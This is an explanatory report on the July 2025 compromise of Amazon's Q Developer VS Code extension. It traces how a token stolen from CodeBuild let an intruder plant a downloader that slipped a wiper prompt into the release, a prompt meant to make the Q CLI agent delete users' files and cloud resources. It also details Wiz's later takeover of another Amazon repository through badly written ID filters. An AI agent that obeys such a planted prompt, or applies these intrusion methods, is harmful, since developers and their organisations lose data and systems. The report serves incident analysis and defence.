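# The July 2025 compromise of Amazon's Q Developer coding extension

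## What was attacked, and how does such an extension reach its users?

In July 2025 an outsider put malicious code into the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. The extension is an AI coding assistant made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. The outsider used a stolen access token, a secret string that allowed its holder to change the extension's source code, and AWS released the altered extension on 17 July as version 1.84.0. The code was meant to start a separate Amazon AI agent that runs from the command line and give it a written instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. No damage is known, and according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a syntax error kept the code from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment.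 AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

AWS found that the intruder had a token with write access to the project and used it to commit the malicious code. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who rebuilt the sequence of events from public GitHub records in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, also traced it to a rogue commit. The public first heard of the compromise on 23 July from 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, a news report that drew on the hacker's own account. The hacker claimed instead to have simply submitted a pull request, a proposed change that anyone may send to a public project. That claim easily leads to the common retelling in which Amazon's staff reviewed and accepted the malicious code.

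According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), a short technical note from a software-security company, the attacker added a function that invoked Amazon's command-line agent with a malicious prompt. Another common description wrongly says that the attacker rewrote the standing instructions of the assistant inside the editor.

### The extension and the command-line agent

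In mid-2025, Amazon Q Developer was a family of tools that AWS offered in several code editors, on the command line, in the web console where customers manage their cloud accounts, and in the chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams. Amazon Q Developer had a free tier and a paid tier that cost $19 per user per month. Only the VS Code extension and the command-line agent were involved in the incident.

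An extension is an add-on program that runs inside a code editor with the user's own permissions. Amazon's started with inline suggestions, which complete code as the developer types, and later gained a chat panel. Amazon added an agent mode on 1 May 2025. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer announces a new agentic coding experience in the IDE* (2025) presents it as a way to have the assistant modify files and run commands from a plain-language request (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with its surrounding tools). AWS's blog walkthrough, *Intelligent coding at your fingertips*, shows a developer asking for a new project. The assistant proposes a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and the panel displays Run and Reject buttons and waits for the developer to click. It shows file edits as a comparison of old and new text, with an option to undo each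 one.

The Q CLI is Amazon Q's command-line agent, a program that developers install separately and use in a terminal window. It became an agent on 6 March 2025, two months before the extension did. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer announces a new CLI agent within the command line* (2025) described it as able to read and write local files and query cloud resources. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model. In the launch demonstration, AWS's *A lightning fast, new agentic coding experience*, an employee asked the agent to set up a web application, and it ran the same commands he would have typed himself. Later he asked it to connect the application to a database table, but he had forgotten which of Amazon's data-centre regions the table was in. The agent searched one region, didn't find the table, and tried the next.

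He also mentioned in passing that he had disabled confirmations. According to an October 2025 version of AWS's *Built-in Tools*, the program's reference documentation, the Q CLI's agent can read files without asking by default, but needs the user's consent to run a shell command, write a file or make a call to Amazon's cloud. Users can relax these rules for particular commands or switch to an automatic mode that drops them. A guide by Kiro Community advises against the automatic mode for anyone working on live cloud systems.

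By July 2025 both the extension and the Q CLI could run shell commands, but they were separate programs with separate safeguards. The Run and Reject buttons applied only to what the extension's own assistant proposed in its chat panel. Code elsewhere in the extension could start the Q CLI directly, as it could any other program on the machine, bypassing those buttons. This would fail on a computer that had the extension but not the Q CLI.

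### What an extension may do on a developer's machine

VS Code runs all extensions in a component called the extension host, which has the same permissions as the editor itself. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* states that an extension can therefore read and write files, make network requests and run external programs. VS Code has no per-extension permissions like those on a phone, where an app must request access to the camera or the contact list. A colour theme and an AI agent get the same access, which in practice covers nearly everything the logged-in developer could do by hand.

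For a developer who works with Amazon's cloud, this includes the access keys to it. The AWS CLI is Amazon's command-line tool for managing cloud resources. It contains no AI and is separate from the similarly named Q CLI. When a developer enters access keys during setup, the tool saves them in a plain text file in the user's home directory, according to AWS's documentation. The file can hold several named profiles, so the keys to a test account and to a company's production systems may be in the same file. Any program running as that user can read them. AWS recommends single sign-on instead, which does not use the credentials file but still stores session tokens in a folder on the same disk.

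The Q CLI has no cloud permissions of its own and uses whatever credentials it finds on the machine, according to Kiro Community's guide. The harm a hijacked agent could do therefore varied greatly between developers. An administrator's key would have let it delete all of an organisation's databases, whereas a read-only key, which the guide recommends, would have let it list them but not delete any.

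### From a proposed change to an installed update

Amazon develops the extension in a public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting service that Microsoft owns. The repository, named aws-toolkit-vscode, holds the source code and its history for both Amazon Q and a sister extension, the AWS Toolkit. On the repository's front page, AWS invites bug reports, code reviews and pull requests from anyone. Strangers can read everything in the repository, including the scripts that build the product, but public access does not let them change any of it.

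AWS's contributing guide for the project, as it stood in 2024, explains how an outside developer can propose a change, such as a fix to the chat panel. The developer makes a personal copy of the repository (a "fork") and edits the code there. They save the edit as a commit, a recorded change identified by a hash, which is a string of characters computed from its contents. If customers would notice the difference, they also add a line to the changelog. Then they open a pull request, a proposal to add the change to Amazon's repository. None of these steps changes Amazon's own copy of the code.

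The source code then goes through a build pipeline, a set of automated steps that test it and turn it into a releasable package. Amazon runs this project's pipeline on CodeBuild, its own hosted build service. A CodeBuild job ran all the tests on every pull request and posted the result for the contributor to see. The service therefore routinely ran code from strangers before anyone at Amazon had to approve it.

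A maintainer, a person with permission to write to the repository, then reviews the change. They read the proposed lines, ask for corrections and either merge the change or decline it. On most projects, this is the only point at which someone with the power to refuse a change reads it line by line.

Like maintainers, automated steps often need to write to a repository, for instance to record a new version number. They authenticate with an access token, and GitHub grants the token's permissions to whoever presents it. If those permissions include writing, the holder can add a commit directly, without a pull request or a reviewer, unless the project's owners have set up rules that block this.

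Once a change is in the main line of the code, packaging turns the source into a single installable .vsix file. Microsoft's *Publishing Extensions*, the official instructions for extension makers, describes a script that a project can have run every time someone packages it, typically to translate the source into the form the editor executes. Packaging can therefore run code from the repository and alter what goes into the file, so someone who has read the source may not have read everything that ships.

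The finished package goes to the Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft's store for extensions. A publisher can upload it by hand or with a command that uses a Marketplace access token, separate from any GitHub token. The publisher may have someone test the build and read the changelog before approving the release, or may let the pipeline publish it unattended. For version 1.84.0, AWS's bulletin says the malicious commit was "automatically included in a release".

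Microsoft runs its own checks before an update becomes available, and those it describes are automated. It scans each package with several antivirus engines, runs the extension in an isolated virtual machine to watch its behaviour, and searches for passwords and keys the publisher may have left inside by mistake. It then signs the package, and VS Code verifies the signature on installation to guard against tampering between the store and the user. The signature does not show that anyone reviewed the source code, and a package built from a compromised repository is signed like any other.

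The last step is the update on the user's computer. VS Code checks for new versions, installs them automatically and then prompts the user to restart the extension host, according to Microsoft's *Extension Marketplace*. Since early 2025, the editor has asked users whether they trust a publisher, but only when they first install an extension from that publisher. That answer also covers later versions. Users can turn off automatic updates, but most presumably do not.

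In July 2025, VS Code also had no built-in waiting period before installing extension updates. Microsoft added one in June 2026. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reported that VS Code would wait two hours before automatically installing new versions, so that someone might catch a malicious one first, but that trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI were exempt. Many developers thought two hours was far too short because some compromises are discovered only after days or weeks. Microsoft's current documentation gives a default of 12 hours.

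This process relies heavily on the pull request reviewer. Code that enters the repository without that review will go through packaging, the Marketplace and the automatic update, and ordinarily no person reads it at any of those steps.

### What the figure of 964,000 installs counts

Much of the coverage cited a figure of about one million. PC Gamer's *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's 'AI security theater'* said nearly a million users were "potentially exposed", and Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, repeated speculation that a working prompt might have put one million developers at risk. The figure comes from the extension's Marketplace page. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) described it more carefully, saying that people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since it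 joined the Marketplace.

The install figure is a running total over the extension's whole life. Microsoft's *EventCounts interface*, which defines the Marketplace's statistics, describes "install" as the number of times an extension was installed, and records uninstalls only for add-ons to Microsoft's online development service. If the public page draws on the same statistics, a developer who tried Amazon Q for an afternoon in 2024 and removed it is still counted, and one who installed it on a laptop and a desktop may well be counted twice. The number of people using the extension in July 2025 was probably a good deal lower, but the install figure doesn't show how much lower.

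The number of developers who received version 1.84.0 is different again. AWS released that version on 17 July, and it was no longer available by 23 July, when JFrog published its note. To get it, a developer had to install or update the extension within those six days or so. VS Code updates only enabled extensions, and by default it does not update those installed by hand from a .vsix file. A developer whose computer was off that week would have gone straight from 1.83 or earlier to 1.85.0.

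The Marketplace count also leaves out copies that people obtained elsewhere, though this error is smaller than the overcount. AWS told customers to update "any forked or derivative copies" as well. AWS's bulletin gives no figure for installations of 1.84.0. The 964,000 is best read as a sign that the extension was popular, which made it an attractive target, rather than as a count of people at risk.

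### The product since then

AWS is retiring the extension. Its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* closed new sign-ups from 15 May 2026 and set 30 April 2027 as the end of support for the plugins in all code editors. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support* gives the same end date. Existing subscribers can use the extension until then and will receive fixes for critical bugs. The replacement is Kiro, an Amazon coding environment in which developers write a structured specification and AI agents work from it. AWS said it was replacing the extension because developers need a tool built around the whole project, and the announcement does not mention the July 2025 incident. The Q CLI had already become the Kiro CLI by the end of 2025, when AWS's *Using Amazon Q Developer on the command line* (2025) was little more than a notice of the change. Amazon Q Developer continues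 in the web console and in the chat programs.

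## How did an outsider get write access, and was that route closed?

The intruder got write access by taking a GitHub token from the automated system that Amazon used to test proposed changes. AWS (2025) described the method in a security bulletin, *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (AWS-2025-016). A stranger opens a pull request, CodeBuild builds and tests it automatically, and the submitted code reads the project's GitHub token from the build's memory. If the token has write access, the stranger can use it to change the repository. AWS found that the intruder had obtained the token for two repositories this way. One was aws-toolkit-vscode, which holds the Amazon Q extension, and the other was the AWS SDK for .NET, a library for using Amazon's cloud from programs on Microsoft's .NET platform.

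On this account, the theft required CodeBuild to run a pull request, but nobody at Amazon had to merge it. People easily confuse running a pull request with merging it. *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, an article from the technology news site The Stack, quotes the AWS expert Corey Quinn as saying of the hacker's pull request that "It got merged".

### From a pull request to a stolen token

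CodeBuild routinely tested outsiders' changes. AWS wrote in the project's 2024 contributing guide that "each pull request is processed by an AWS CodeBuild job". AWS may have restricted these builds between 2024 and the attack, but the theft implies that CodeBuild was still building at least some outsiders' code.

Testing a program means running it, and a pull request can change any file in the project, including the tests and the scripts that build the program. It can also add a library whose installer runs its own code. According to *CodeBreach*, a January 2026 report by the cloud-security company Wiz, anyone who controls the source code can run arbitrary code in the vast majority of build systems. A test service has to run submitted code to be useful, so this is not in itself a defect.

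The usual precaution is to run code from a pull request in a temporary, isolated environment. This protects Amazon's other computers from malicious code, but it does not protect anything CodeBuild brings into the environment, which included the token. AWS explained that CodeBuild needs GitHub credentials to fetch the source code, run the build and set up webhooks, the automatic messages GitHub sends to CodeBuild when someone opens or changes a pull request. By default, those credentials were in the build environment's memory.

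A memory dump is a copy of a running program's working memory. Submitted code could dump the memory of the process that held the token, search the copy for it and send the token out. Encrypting the token on disk or masking it in the build logs would not have prevented this, because a program needs the token in readable form to use it. A stolen token works from any computer until someone revokes it.

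An attacker could also hide the evidence from maintainers, according to The Stack. The attacker opens a harmless-looking pull request, adds a malicious commit, waits for the automatic build to run it, and then rewrites the history of their own branch to remove the commit. A maintainer who opens the pull request later sees an ordinary proposal. Nobody has shown that this intruder did so, but it would explain why no one outside Amazon has found the code that took the token.

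Wiz noted in a summary of the flaw that attackers had already used this technique, dumping memory to steal secrets, in the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, a component for GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service.

### Why a test job could change the code

A job that tests pull requests needs to read the code and report whether it passed, but it doesn't need to change the code. In its bulletin on the extension, AWS blamed an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the project's CodeBuild configuration, meaning one with more permissions than the job required.

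Amazon's own instructions partly explain how that happened. GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token. The older "classic" kind has a few broad permissions, called scopes. In the CodeBuild manual, AWS tells customers that a classic token must have the "repo" scope, which gives full control, including write access. With the newer "fine-grained" kind, the owner can choose permissions one by one and make access to the code read-only. A team that followed the manual and connected CodeBuild to GitHub with a classic token would therefore have had a token with write access to its repository.

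AWS has not published which kind of token the Amazon Q project used. The token that Wiz took from another Amazon repository a month later was a classic one with the repo scope, and it belonged to an account that Amazon used for automated releases. The Amazon Q token may have belonged to a similar account. In Zenity Labs' timeline, an account called aws-toolkit-automation created a tag (a named pointer to a version of the code) in the middle of the intruder's activity on 13 July. That would make sense if the stolen token belonged to that account, but Bargury listed the question of who triggered it as unsolved.

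Amazon had also been warned about such tokens. In January 2023 Halborn, a security company, reported a different way to extract the GitHub token from CodeBuild. A client had worried about a highly privileged token stored there, and Carlos Polop, who led Halborn's testing team, found that someone with enough permissions in the client's AWS account could modify a build project to leak the token in plain text. CodeBuild was supposed to prevent this even for administrators. Amazon fixed the leak within about five weeks. Halborn pointed out at the time that a leaked token might have write access that CodeBuild never used, and that an attacker could use it to plant malicious code in a company's products.

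That is more or less what happened in 2025, except that the intruder needed only a way to get a pull request built, not the high privileges inside AWS that Polop's attacker had to have already. The 2023 fix closed one way of reaching the token but did not reduce the token's permissions.

CodeBuild also offered a safer arrangement, in which it supplied the machines for GitHub Actions and GitHub's service managed the build. In AWS-2025-016, Amazon recommended this feature to public projects that wanted to keep testing strangers' code, because the memory problem did not affect it. According to the CodeBuild manual's revision history, AWS had documented the feature in April 2024, more than a year before the attack.

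### Three accounts of the theft

Bargury's timeline on his personal site, mbgsec (2025), reproduces part of what the hacker told 404 Media. The hacker said they had submitted a pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access", and had received "admin credentials on a silver platter". They inserted their code on 13 July. SC Media dated the pull request to 13 July, which suggests that the break-in and the sabotage happened on the same day. If the hacker's dates are right, the hacker had the credentials for about two weeks before using them to plant the code.

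Amazon's account is in its bulletins, and Bargury's comes from GH Archive, a public, searchable record of GitHub activity.

| | The hacker, via 404 Media | Amazon, in AWS's bulletins | Bargury, at mbgsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of entry | A pull request, then "admin credentials" | A token read from CodeBuild's memory | No matching pull request found |
| Date of entry | End of June 2025 | Not given | No June activity in aws-toolkit-vscode by the account that made the July commits |
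| Extent of access | "Admin" | Write access; token taken for two repositories | Write access, inferred from the commits |
| What outsiders can check | Nothing | The method, but not the particular theft | The archive search |

The hacker's account and Amazon's most likely describe the same event. In both, someone with no standing in the project submitted a pull request and then obtained credentials they should not have had. The hacker's phrase "on a silver platter" might well describe a pull request that ran automatically with a powerful token within reach, even though it suggests that somebody at Amazon handed over access. The late-June date comes only from the hacker.

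Bargury's search appears to contradict that date. He searched GH Archive for June activity in the aws-toolkit-vscode repository by lkmanka58, the account that made the malicious commits in July, and found none. This is decent evidence that lkmanka58 did not open a pull request there in June, but weak evidence that nobody connected with the attack did. The hacker mentioned "a random account", and someone planning to steal a token has good reason to use a throwaway one. The search also left out the .NET repository. AWS used the singular, "the source code repository access token", for both repositories, so one token may have given access to both, and the intruder could have taken it from either.

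After Amazon published its explanation, Bargury reported on mbgsec that no pull requests had been deleted in June 2025, but he did not describe how he had checked. His finding narrows the possibilities, though a malicious commit can disappear even if its pull request remains.

Bargury also found that evidence was disappearing. He had recovered part of the July activity using commit hashes listed in GH Archive, because GitHub usually still displays a commit to anyone who has its hash, even after someone deletes its branch. By the time of his second post, however, the lkmanka58 account and its repositories were gone. He had looked at one of the repositories the day before. It was called code_whisperer and was created on 13 June, exactly a month before the malicious commits. CodeWhisperer was Amazon's earlier name for the product that became Amazon Q Developer. The code tried to obtain temporary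 permissions in an AWS account through GitHub's automation. This shows that the account's owner was experimenting with Amazon's cloud by mid-June, which fits the hacker's timeline. But an ordinary customer setting up a project could have written the same code, and Bargury did not claim that it was connected to the token.

The claim that the token was stolen through CodeBuild rests on Amazon's word, since only Amazon has the build records, but there are good reasons to accept it. Amazon had little to gain from inventing a weakness in a service it sells. Researchers at the Institute of Information Engineering, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had shown that the method worked and reported it to Amazon, which credited them in AWS-2025-016. AWS also wrote that it had identified the extension's badly scoped token while investigating the CodeBuild issue, so the researchers' report may have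 led Amazon to the cause of the intrusion. Wiz later took a token from CodeBuild in much the same way.

Several facts are still not public. "We still haven't seen the commit that actually got that token out", Bargury told The Stack. He asked Amazon to release the pull requests and to say when the token was stolen, whether it worked only on aws-toolkit-vscode or across all of Amazon's GitHub repositories, and how long Amazon's repositories had been open to the attack. He also said his own research had found the weakness "well beyond the two repos AWS mentioned", although he gave no list in the article. Amazon's July bulletins named the two repositories but did not address his other points.

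The most important unanswered question is how many repositories the token could access. Even a token limited to aws-toolkit-vscode would have put two products at risk, because that repository produces both the AWS Toolkit and Amazon Q extensions. A token valid across the organisation would have exposed many more, and in that case it would not be very reassuring that the one known attack was harmless.

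### The repairs of July and August 2025

Amazon revoked the stolen token and issued a new one, but did not say whether the new one had fewer permissions. A spokesperson said the company had "fully mitigated the issue in both repositories" (statement reproduced in Bargury, *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, mbgsec, 2025).

The other repair was to CodeBuild itself, so it affected every customer. AWS added protections against memory dumps for builds that run in containers in "unprivileged mode". A container is an isolated space where a program runs on a shared machine, and in unprivileged mode the program has no administrator's control over that machine. AWS did not claim to have protected builds that need such control, for instance to create containers of their own.

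Amazon's bulletin acknowledged that a build executes whatever contributors commit, so their code can access anything the build environment can. Protecting the memory makes one kind of theft harder but doesn't change that access. Amazon therefore "strongly" recommended that customers stop automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors. They could turn off automatic builds entirely, exclude only pull requests, or use a filter to allow only pull requests from listed people. Amazon told customers who had been building untrusted contributors' code with a token that had write access to replace the token and check their GitHub logs for actions taken with CodeBuild's credentials that CodeBuild itself would not take.

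On 7 August 2025, two weeks after the bulletin, AWS added another option to the CodeBuild manual, an approval gate for pull requests. According to the manual page, *Pull request comment approval*, when a stranger opens a pull request, CodeBuild does not run it and marks the build as failed, with a message that it needs approval. A trusted contributor can then review the change and approve it by posting a comment that contains a command and the hash of the latest commit. CodeBuild checks that the commenter has a suitable role in the project and then builds that commit. By default, anyone who can write to the repository can approve pull requests, and their own run without approval.

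Tying approval to the hash is sensible because it limits the approval to the exact code the reviewer saw. If approval covered the whole pull request, an attacker could submit something harmless, wait for approval and then add the malicious commit.

Amazon turned the gate on by default only for new projects. Owners of existing projects had to turn it on themselves, and anyone can turn it off. Later that month, Wiz broke into an Amazon project that still relied on a filter.

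### Wiz takes over another Amazon repository

The attack on Amazon Q prompted Wiz to examine how projects used CodeBuild. Since 2021 the service has let customers make their build results public, and a public project also displays its settings, including the filter that determines whose pull requests it will build. Wiz found seven Amazon repositories with public build pages. Four were active and built pull requests automatically: the AWS SDK for JavaScript, two cryptography libraries (AWS-LC and the Amazon Corretto Crypto Provider) and a registry of open data sets.

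All four had a filter of trusted user IDs, one of the defences that Amazon had just recommended to its customers. The filter was meant to list the maintainers' numeric GitHub IDs, but CodeBuild treated the entry as a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. Unless a pattern includes markers for the beginning and the end, it matches any text that contains it. If a maintainer's ID is 123456, for example, a filter consisting of those six digits also lets in the owner of account 226123456.

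The missing markers would have been harmless if nobody could obtain such a number. GitHub, however, hands out IDs in sequence. Accounts from 2008 have five digits and recent ones have nine, so the short IDs of long-standing users turn up again inside the long IDs of new ones. How often this happens is simple to work out. Among any million consecutive numbers, exactly one ends in 123456. The researchers estimated that GitHub creates about 200,000 IDs a day, so the wait between one such number and the next is

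1,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 5 days.

The same calculation gives 50 days for a seven-digit ID. The IDs in the four filters had six or seven digits. A filter that lists several IDs produces matches more often, and one with four six-digit IDs would produce a match about every 30 hours on average. The digits can also appear further to the left in a new ID. Those matches come in blocks of consecutive numbers, but with much longer gaps between the blocks.

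The attacker still has to claim the right ID. GitHub creates 200,000 IDs a day, or more than two a second, so someone signing up by hand would have almost no chance of getting a particular one. The researchers tracked the counter and registered about 200 automated accounts at once when it was about 100 short of their target. One of the accounts received the ID they wanted. They found the method reliable enough to repeat for all four repositories.

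They carried out the takeover only on the JavaScript library. Their pull request fixed a real problem in the library, but it also added a dependency, an outside package that the build would download and run, with code to steal the token. CodeBuild matched the new account's ID against the filter and started the build, and Wiz had the token moments later.

The July memory protection should have stopped the researchers at this last step, but Amazon had applied it to only some of the processes that held the credentials. The researchers read the memory of one it had overlooked.

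The token belonged to aws-sdk-js-automation, an account that regularly published new versions of the library and had full administrator rights over the repository. The token's scopes were slightly narrower than the account's rights but included managing the repository's collaborators, so the researchers used it to invite a GitHub account of their own as an administrator. They could then have written directly to the main branch, approved anyone's pull request or read the project's stored secrets. The token also gave them control of several related repositories, three of them private. They stopped there and reported what they had found.

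An attacker would have gained far more from the JavaScript library than from Amazon Q. Wiz found the library in 66% of cloud environments, and AWS's own web console uses it too. Amazon released a new version every week, so malicious code added shortly before a release could have spread quickly. Wiz did not try this, and a later check might have caught the code. But in the Amazon Q compromise, a commit made with a stolen token had already ended up in an official Amazon release.

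### What is still open

Wiz reported the takeover on 25 August 2025, a month after Amazon published AWS-2025-016. Two days later, Amazon corrected the four filters and revoked the automation account's token. In September it extended the memory protection to the process it had missed, so that unprivileged builds could no longer reach the project's credentials that way. Both companies made the matter public on 15 January 2026.

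In *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), bulletin 2026-002-AWS, Amazon described the filters as "project-specific misconfigurations" and "not an issue in the CodeBuild service itself". Amazon said it had since audited all its open-source GitHub repositories for the same mistake. It had also examined the logs of the public build repositories and concluded that nobody other than Wiz had exploited the mistake.

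This describes the filters accurately but is somewhat generous. The manual did explain that the setting took a regular expression, but all four active projects that Wiz found had got it wrong. If teams at Amazon, which makes the service, write a pattern that looks like a list of names but behaves differently, part of the fault surely lies in the design of the setting. The bad filter also only got the researchers' code into a build. They could steal the token because code in the build could read it, and Amazon had written in July that this issue was "present in all regions for CodeBuild".

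The finding that no one else had exploited the mistake is reassuring, but it covers only people who got past a faulty filter. It does not show whether anyone besides the July intruder had taken tokens from projects that built every pull request with no effective filter, which is closer to what Bargury was asking about.

Wiz accepted that the September change was an improvement but warned that it "isn't bulletproof". According to its report, GitHub credentials are still in the build's memory, and the protection works only while the submitted code runs without administrator rights. An attacker who can also exploit a flaw in the underlying Linux system to gain those rights can get around it, and such flaws are found regularly. Wiz advised customers to prevent untrusted builds from running at all, as Amazon had in July, though the two companies disagree about where the fault lay.

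The route into the Amazon Q repository appears to be closed. The stolen token no longer works, Amazon says it has fixed the repository, and it has searched its other open-source projects for the mistake that let Wiz in. Outsiders can't confirm all of this, but there is no public sign that anyone has used the same route since.

Whether the route is closed for CodeBuild's other customers depends on their settings. A project created before August 2025 may still automatically build pull requests from strangers, using a classic token with write access, unless its owners have changed its configuration. The main obstacle to stealing that token would then be Amazon's improved memory protection. Wiz found a gap in an earlier version of that protection after about a month. Wiz recommended giving each project its own fine-grained token with the fewest permissions it needs, attached to a GitHub account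 with no other privileges. A stolen token that lacked write access to the code would not let a thief do what the July intruder did.

The approval gate is a stronger defence than the memory protection, but it relies on people. Wiz's pull request offered a real fix, and the code that carried out the theft was in a package the request referred to, so a reviewer who read every changed line but didn't open the package could have approved it in good faith. The gate also lets pull requests from trusted accounts through without review, and attackers can steal those accounts. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that attackers had used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, in a campaign that abused automated workflows to steal cloud credentials. If a stolen account already has write permission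 on a project, CodeBuild's default settings would run its pull request immediately.

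## How did the malicious change get into an official release?

The intruder planted the malicious code in two parts on the evening of 13 July 2025. The first was the wiper prompt, an instruction for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The intruder put it in a backup file outside the main branch, the version of the code from which Amazon builds its releases. The second was a downloader, a function the intruder added to the packaging script on the main branch. When Amazon built version 1.84.0 four days later, the downloader fetched the backup file and replaced one of the extension's source files with it.

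Many accounts instead blame a careless reviewer. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) reported that Amazon approved the hacker's pull request without spotting the malicious commands. Koi, a company that tracks malicious extensions, made the same assumption in its post *Amazon’s AI Assistant Almost Nuked a Million Developers’ Production Environments*. Its researchers could not find the pull request and concluded that AWS had removed it.

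A simpler explanation is that there was no pull request for this change. This fits AWS's account of the stolen token, since someone who could write to the repository had no need to ask for a review. Bargury's timeline on mbgsec also lists a commit to the main branch with no pull request attached. However, The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests, so a missing one proves little.

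### Recovering deleted activity

Most of what the public knows about that evening comes from GH Archive, which keeps a copy of GitHub's feed of public events. These events include opening an issue (a public bug report or complaint), adding commits and creating a tag. Deleting something from GitHub does not remove its record from the archive.

The archived record of an issue includes its full text, so Bargury could read complaints that had disappeared from Amazon's repository. The record of a commit includes its hash but not the contents of the changed files, so he used the hashes to look up the commits on GitHub. In a follow-up post on mbgsec (2025), he explained that he had found and analysed the prompt this way, even though someone had since deleted the tag that led to it.

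The archive's times are also more trustworthy than the dates in the commits. Git, the program that records a project's history, normally takes a commit's date from the computer of the person making it, and that person can change the date. GitHub times the events in its feed with its own clock.

The archive covers only public activity, so it contains nothing about the builds on Amazon's servers or whether anyone at Amazon looked at the release before it went out.

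### The events of 13 July

Bargury's timeline gives the following sequence, with all times in UTC.

| Time | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | lkmanka58 | Opened an issue attacking Amazon Q |
| 13 July, 19:26 | atonaamz | Committed a backup file with nothing visibly harmful in it |
| 13 July, 19:41 | aws-toolkit-automation | Created a tag named "stability" |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 | Committed the wiper prompt to the backup file |
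| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 | Committed the downloader to the main branch (commit 678851b) |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon | Released version 1.84.0 |

In the morning issue, lkmanka58 complained that Amazon Q's functions did not exist and that its output was pre-written messages. lkmanka58 also urged people to boycott the product and called it "a donkey with a keyboard". A second issue from the same account was more vulgar.

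The backup file appeared in the evening, with a commit message about using a "stable backup". It was a version of the code that runs when the extension starts, and Bargury found nothing wrong with it. One line ran an external command that only printed the name of the current folder and looked like leftover debugging. Forty-four minutes later, in a commit with the message "Shut it down", lkmanka58 changed that line to start the Q CLI and pass it the wiper prompt.

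The downloader found the file through the "stability" tag. When aws-toolkit-automation created the tag, nobody had yet committed the prompt. AWS confirmed that the released package contained the malicious code, so the tag must have pointed to the version with the prompt by the time of the build, presumably because someone had moved it. The archive's record of the tag has no hash, which Bargury thought might mean an empty tag or a forced change.

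The same record lists the type of account that created the tag as "user". From this, Bargury inferred that a person had manually triggered an automated process. But GitHub uses the same label for actions taken with a user account's access token, so the intruder may have created the tag with the stolen token.

Fetching the file through a movable tag also helped the intruder, because the downloader would take whatever the tag pointed to at build time. Anyone who could still write to the repository could have swapped the file during those four days without touching the main branch again. An engineer who noticed the downloader on Monday and checked the file might have seen something different from what customers received on Thursday. There is no sign that the intruder made such a swap after Sunday.

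The role of atonaamz remains unexplained. Besides the backup file, the account made a genuine commit whose details the intruder copied. Bargury asked whether its owner was "a benign bystander used as cover". In later remarks quoted by The Stack, he described the attacker as taking over a file that someone else had created. The intruder could also have committed the file under that name, because Git accepts any name and email address. No public evidence suggests that the account's owner took part in the attack.

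### Why the change was hard to notice

The only malicious code on the main branch was the downloader, which contained no instruction to delete anything. The prompt never entered that branch, and anyone who read the current source code or searched it for suspicious instructions would have found the real startup file unaltered.

Koi reported that the downloader's commit was 67 lines long. Koi also found that the function first checked that the build was for Amazon Q rather than the AWS Toolkit, and that it was a production build, meaning one intended for customers. If either check failed, the function stopped and packaging continued as normal.

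The code that Koi published downloads the replacement file from Amazon's own repository, although Koi wrote that the file came from a repository the attacker controlled. Using Amazon's repository probably made the download less conspicuous, because build servers often fetch files from their own project on GitHub. A rule against contacting unfamiliar websites would not have blocked it.

Because of the production condition, ordinary test builds used the real startup file, while the release build used the replacement. The tests could therefore pass without anyone running the code that customers would receive.

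People outside Amazon who tested the extension before the release may also have found nothing wrong with it. AWS explained in its 2024 contributing guide that its pipeline automatically published a test package built from the main branch and kept it up to date with the latest code. If AWS still did this in July 2025, anyone could have downloaded a package built after the downloader was added. But that package would have been clean unless the pipeline treated it as a production build.

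The intruder also disguised the downloader's commit by giving it the same message as the genuine commit by atonaamz, which described a small fix to how the extension handles suggested edits. Bargury noticed that the two commits also had the same author date, the date a change was supposedly written, although they changed different files.

Such pairs are common in Git because developers often copy a commit from one branch to another, and the copy normally keeps the original message and author date. Someone skimming the project's history could easily have taken the second entry for a harmless duplicate. Checking the list of changed files would have exposed the disguise, since a fix for suggested edits has no obvious reason to alter the packaging script.

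### The checks that could have caught it

The downloader was on the main branch for most of a working week before Amazon released version 1.84.0. It was there from Sunday evening to Thursday evening, about a minute less than four days.

The intruder bypassed review before the commit, although the project did have reviewers. Three of them looked at the pull request that removed the downloader on 18 July. Bargury checked the pull requests before and after it and found that three was more than usual.

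GitHub's branch protection rules, which can block direct commits to the main branch, could have forced the downloader through the same kind of review. Repository owners can exempt particular accounts from these rules, and they might well exempt one that automatically updates version numbers. AWS has not published the settings for aws-toolkit-vscode, so outsiders can't tell whether the repository had no such rule or the stolen token belonged to an exempt account.

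AWS wrote in its CodeBuild bulletin that the weakness could lead to unapproved changes "absent sufficient repository controls and credential scoping". Since the intruder did make unapproved changes, the repository's controls were presumably too weak, in addition to the token being too powerful. Matt Moore, the chief technology officer of the security company Chainguard, said in TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security* that "robust branch protections" or a requirement that developers sign their commits cryptographically might have made the attack impossible. Moore was commenting from outside Amazon and did not claim to know how the company had configured the repository.

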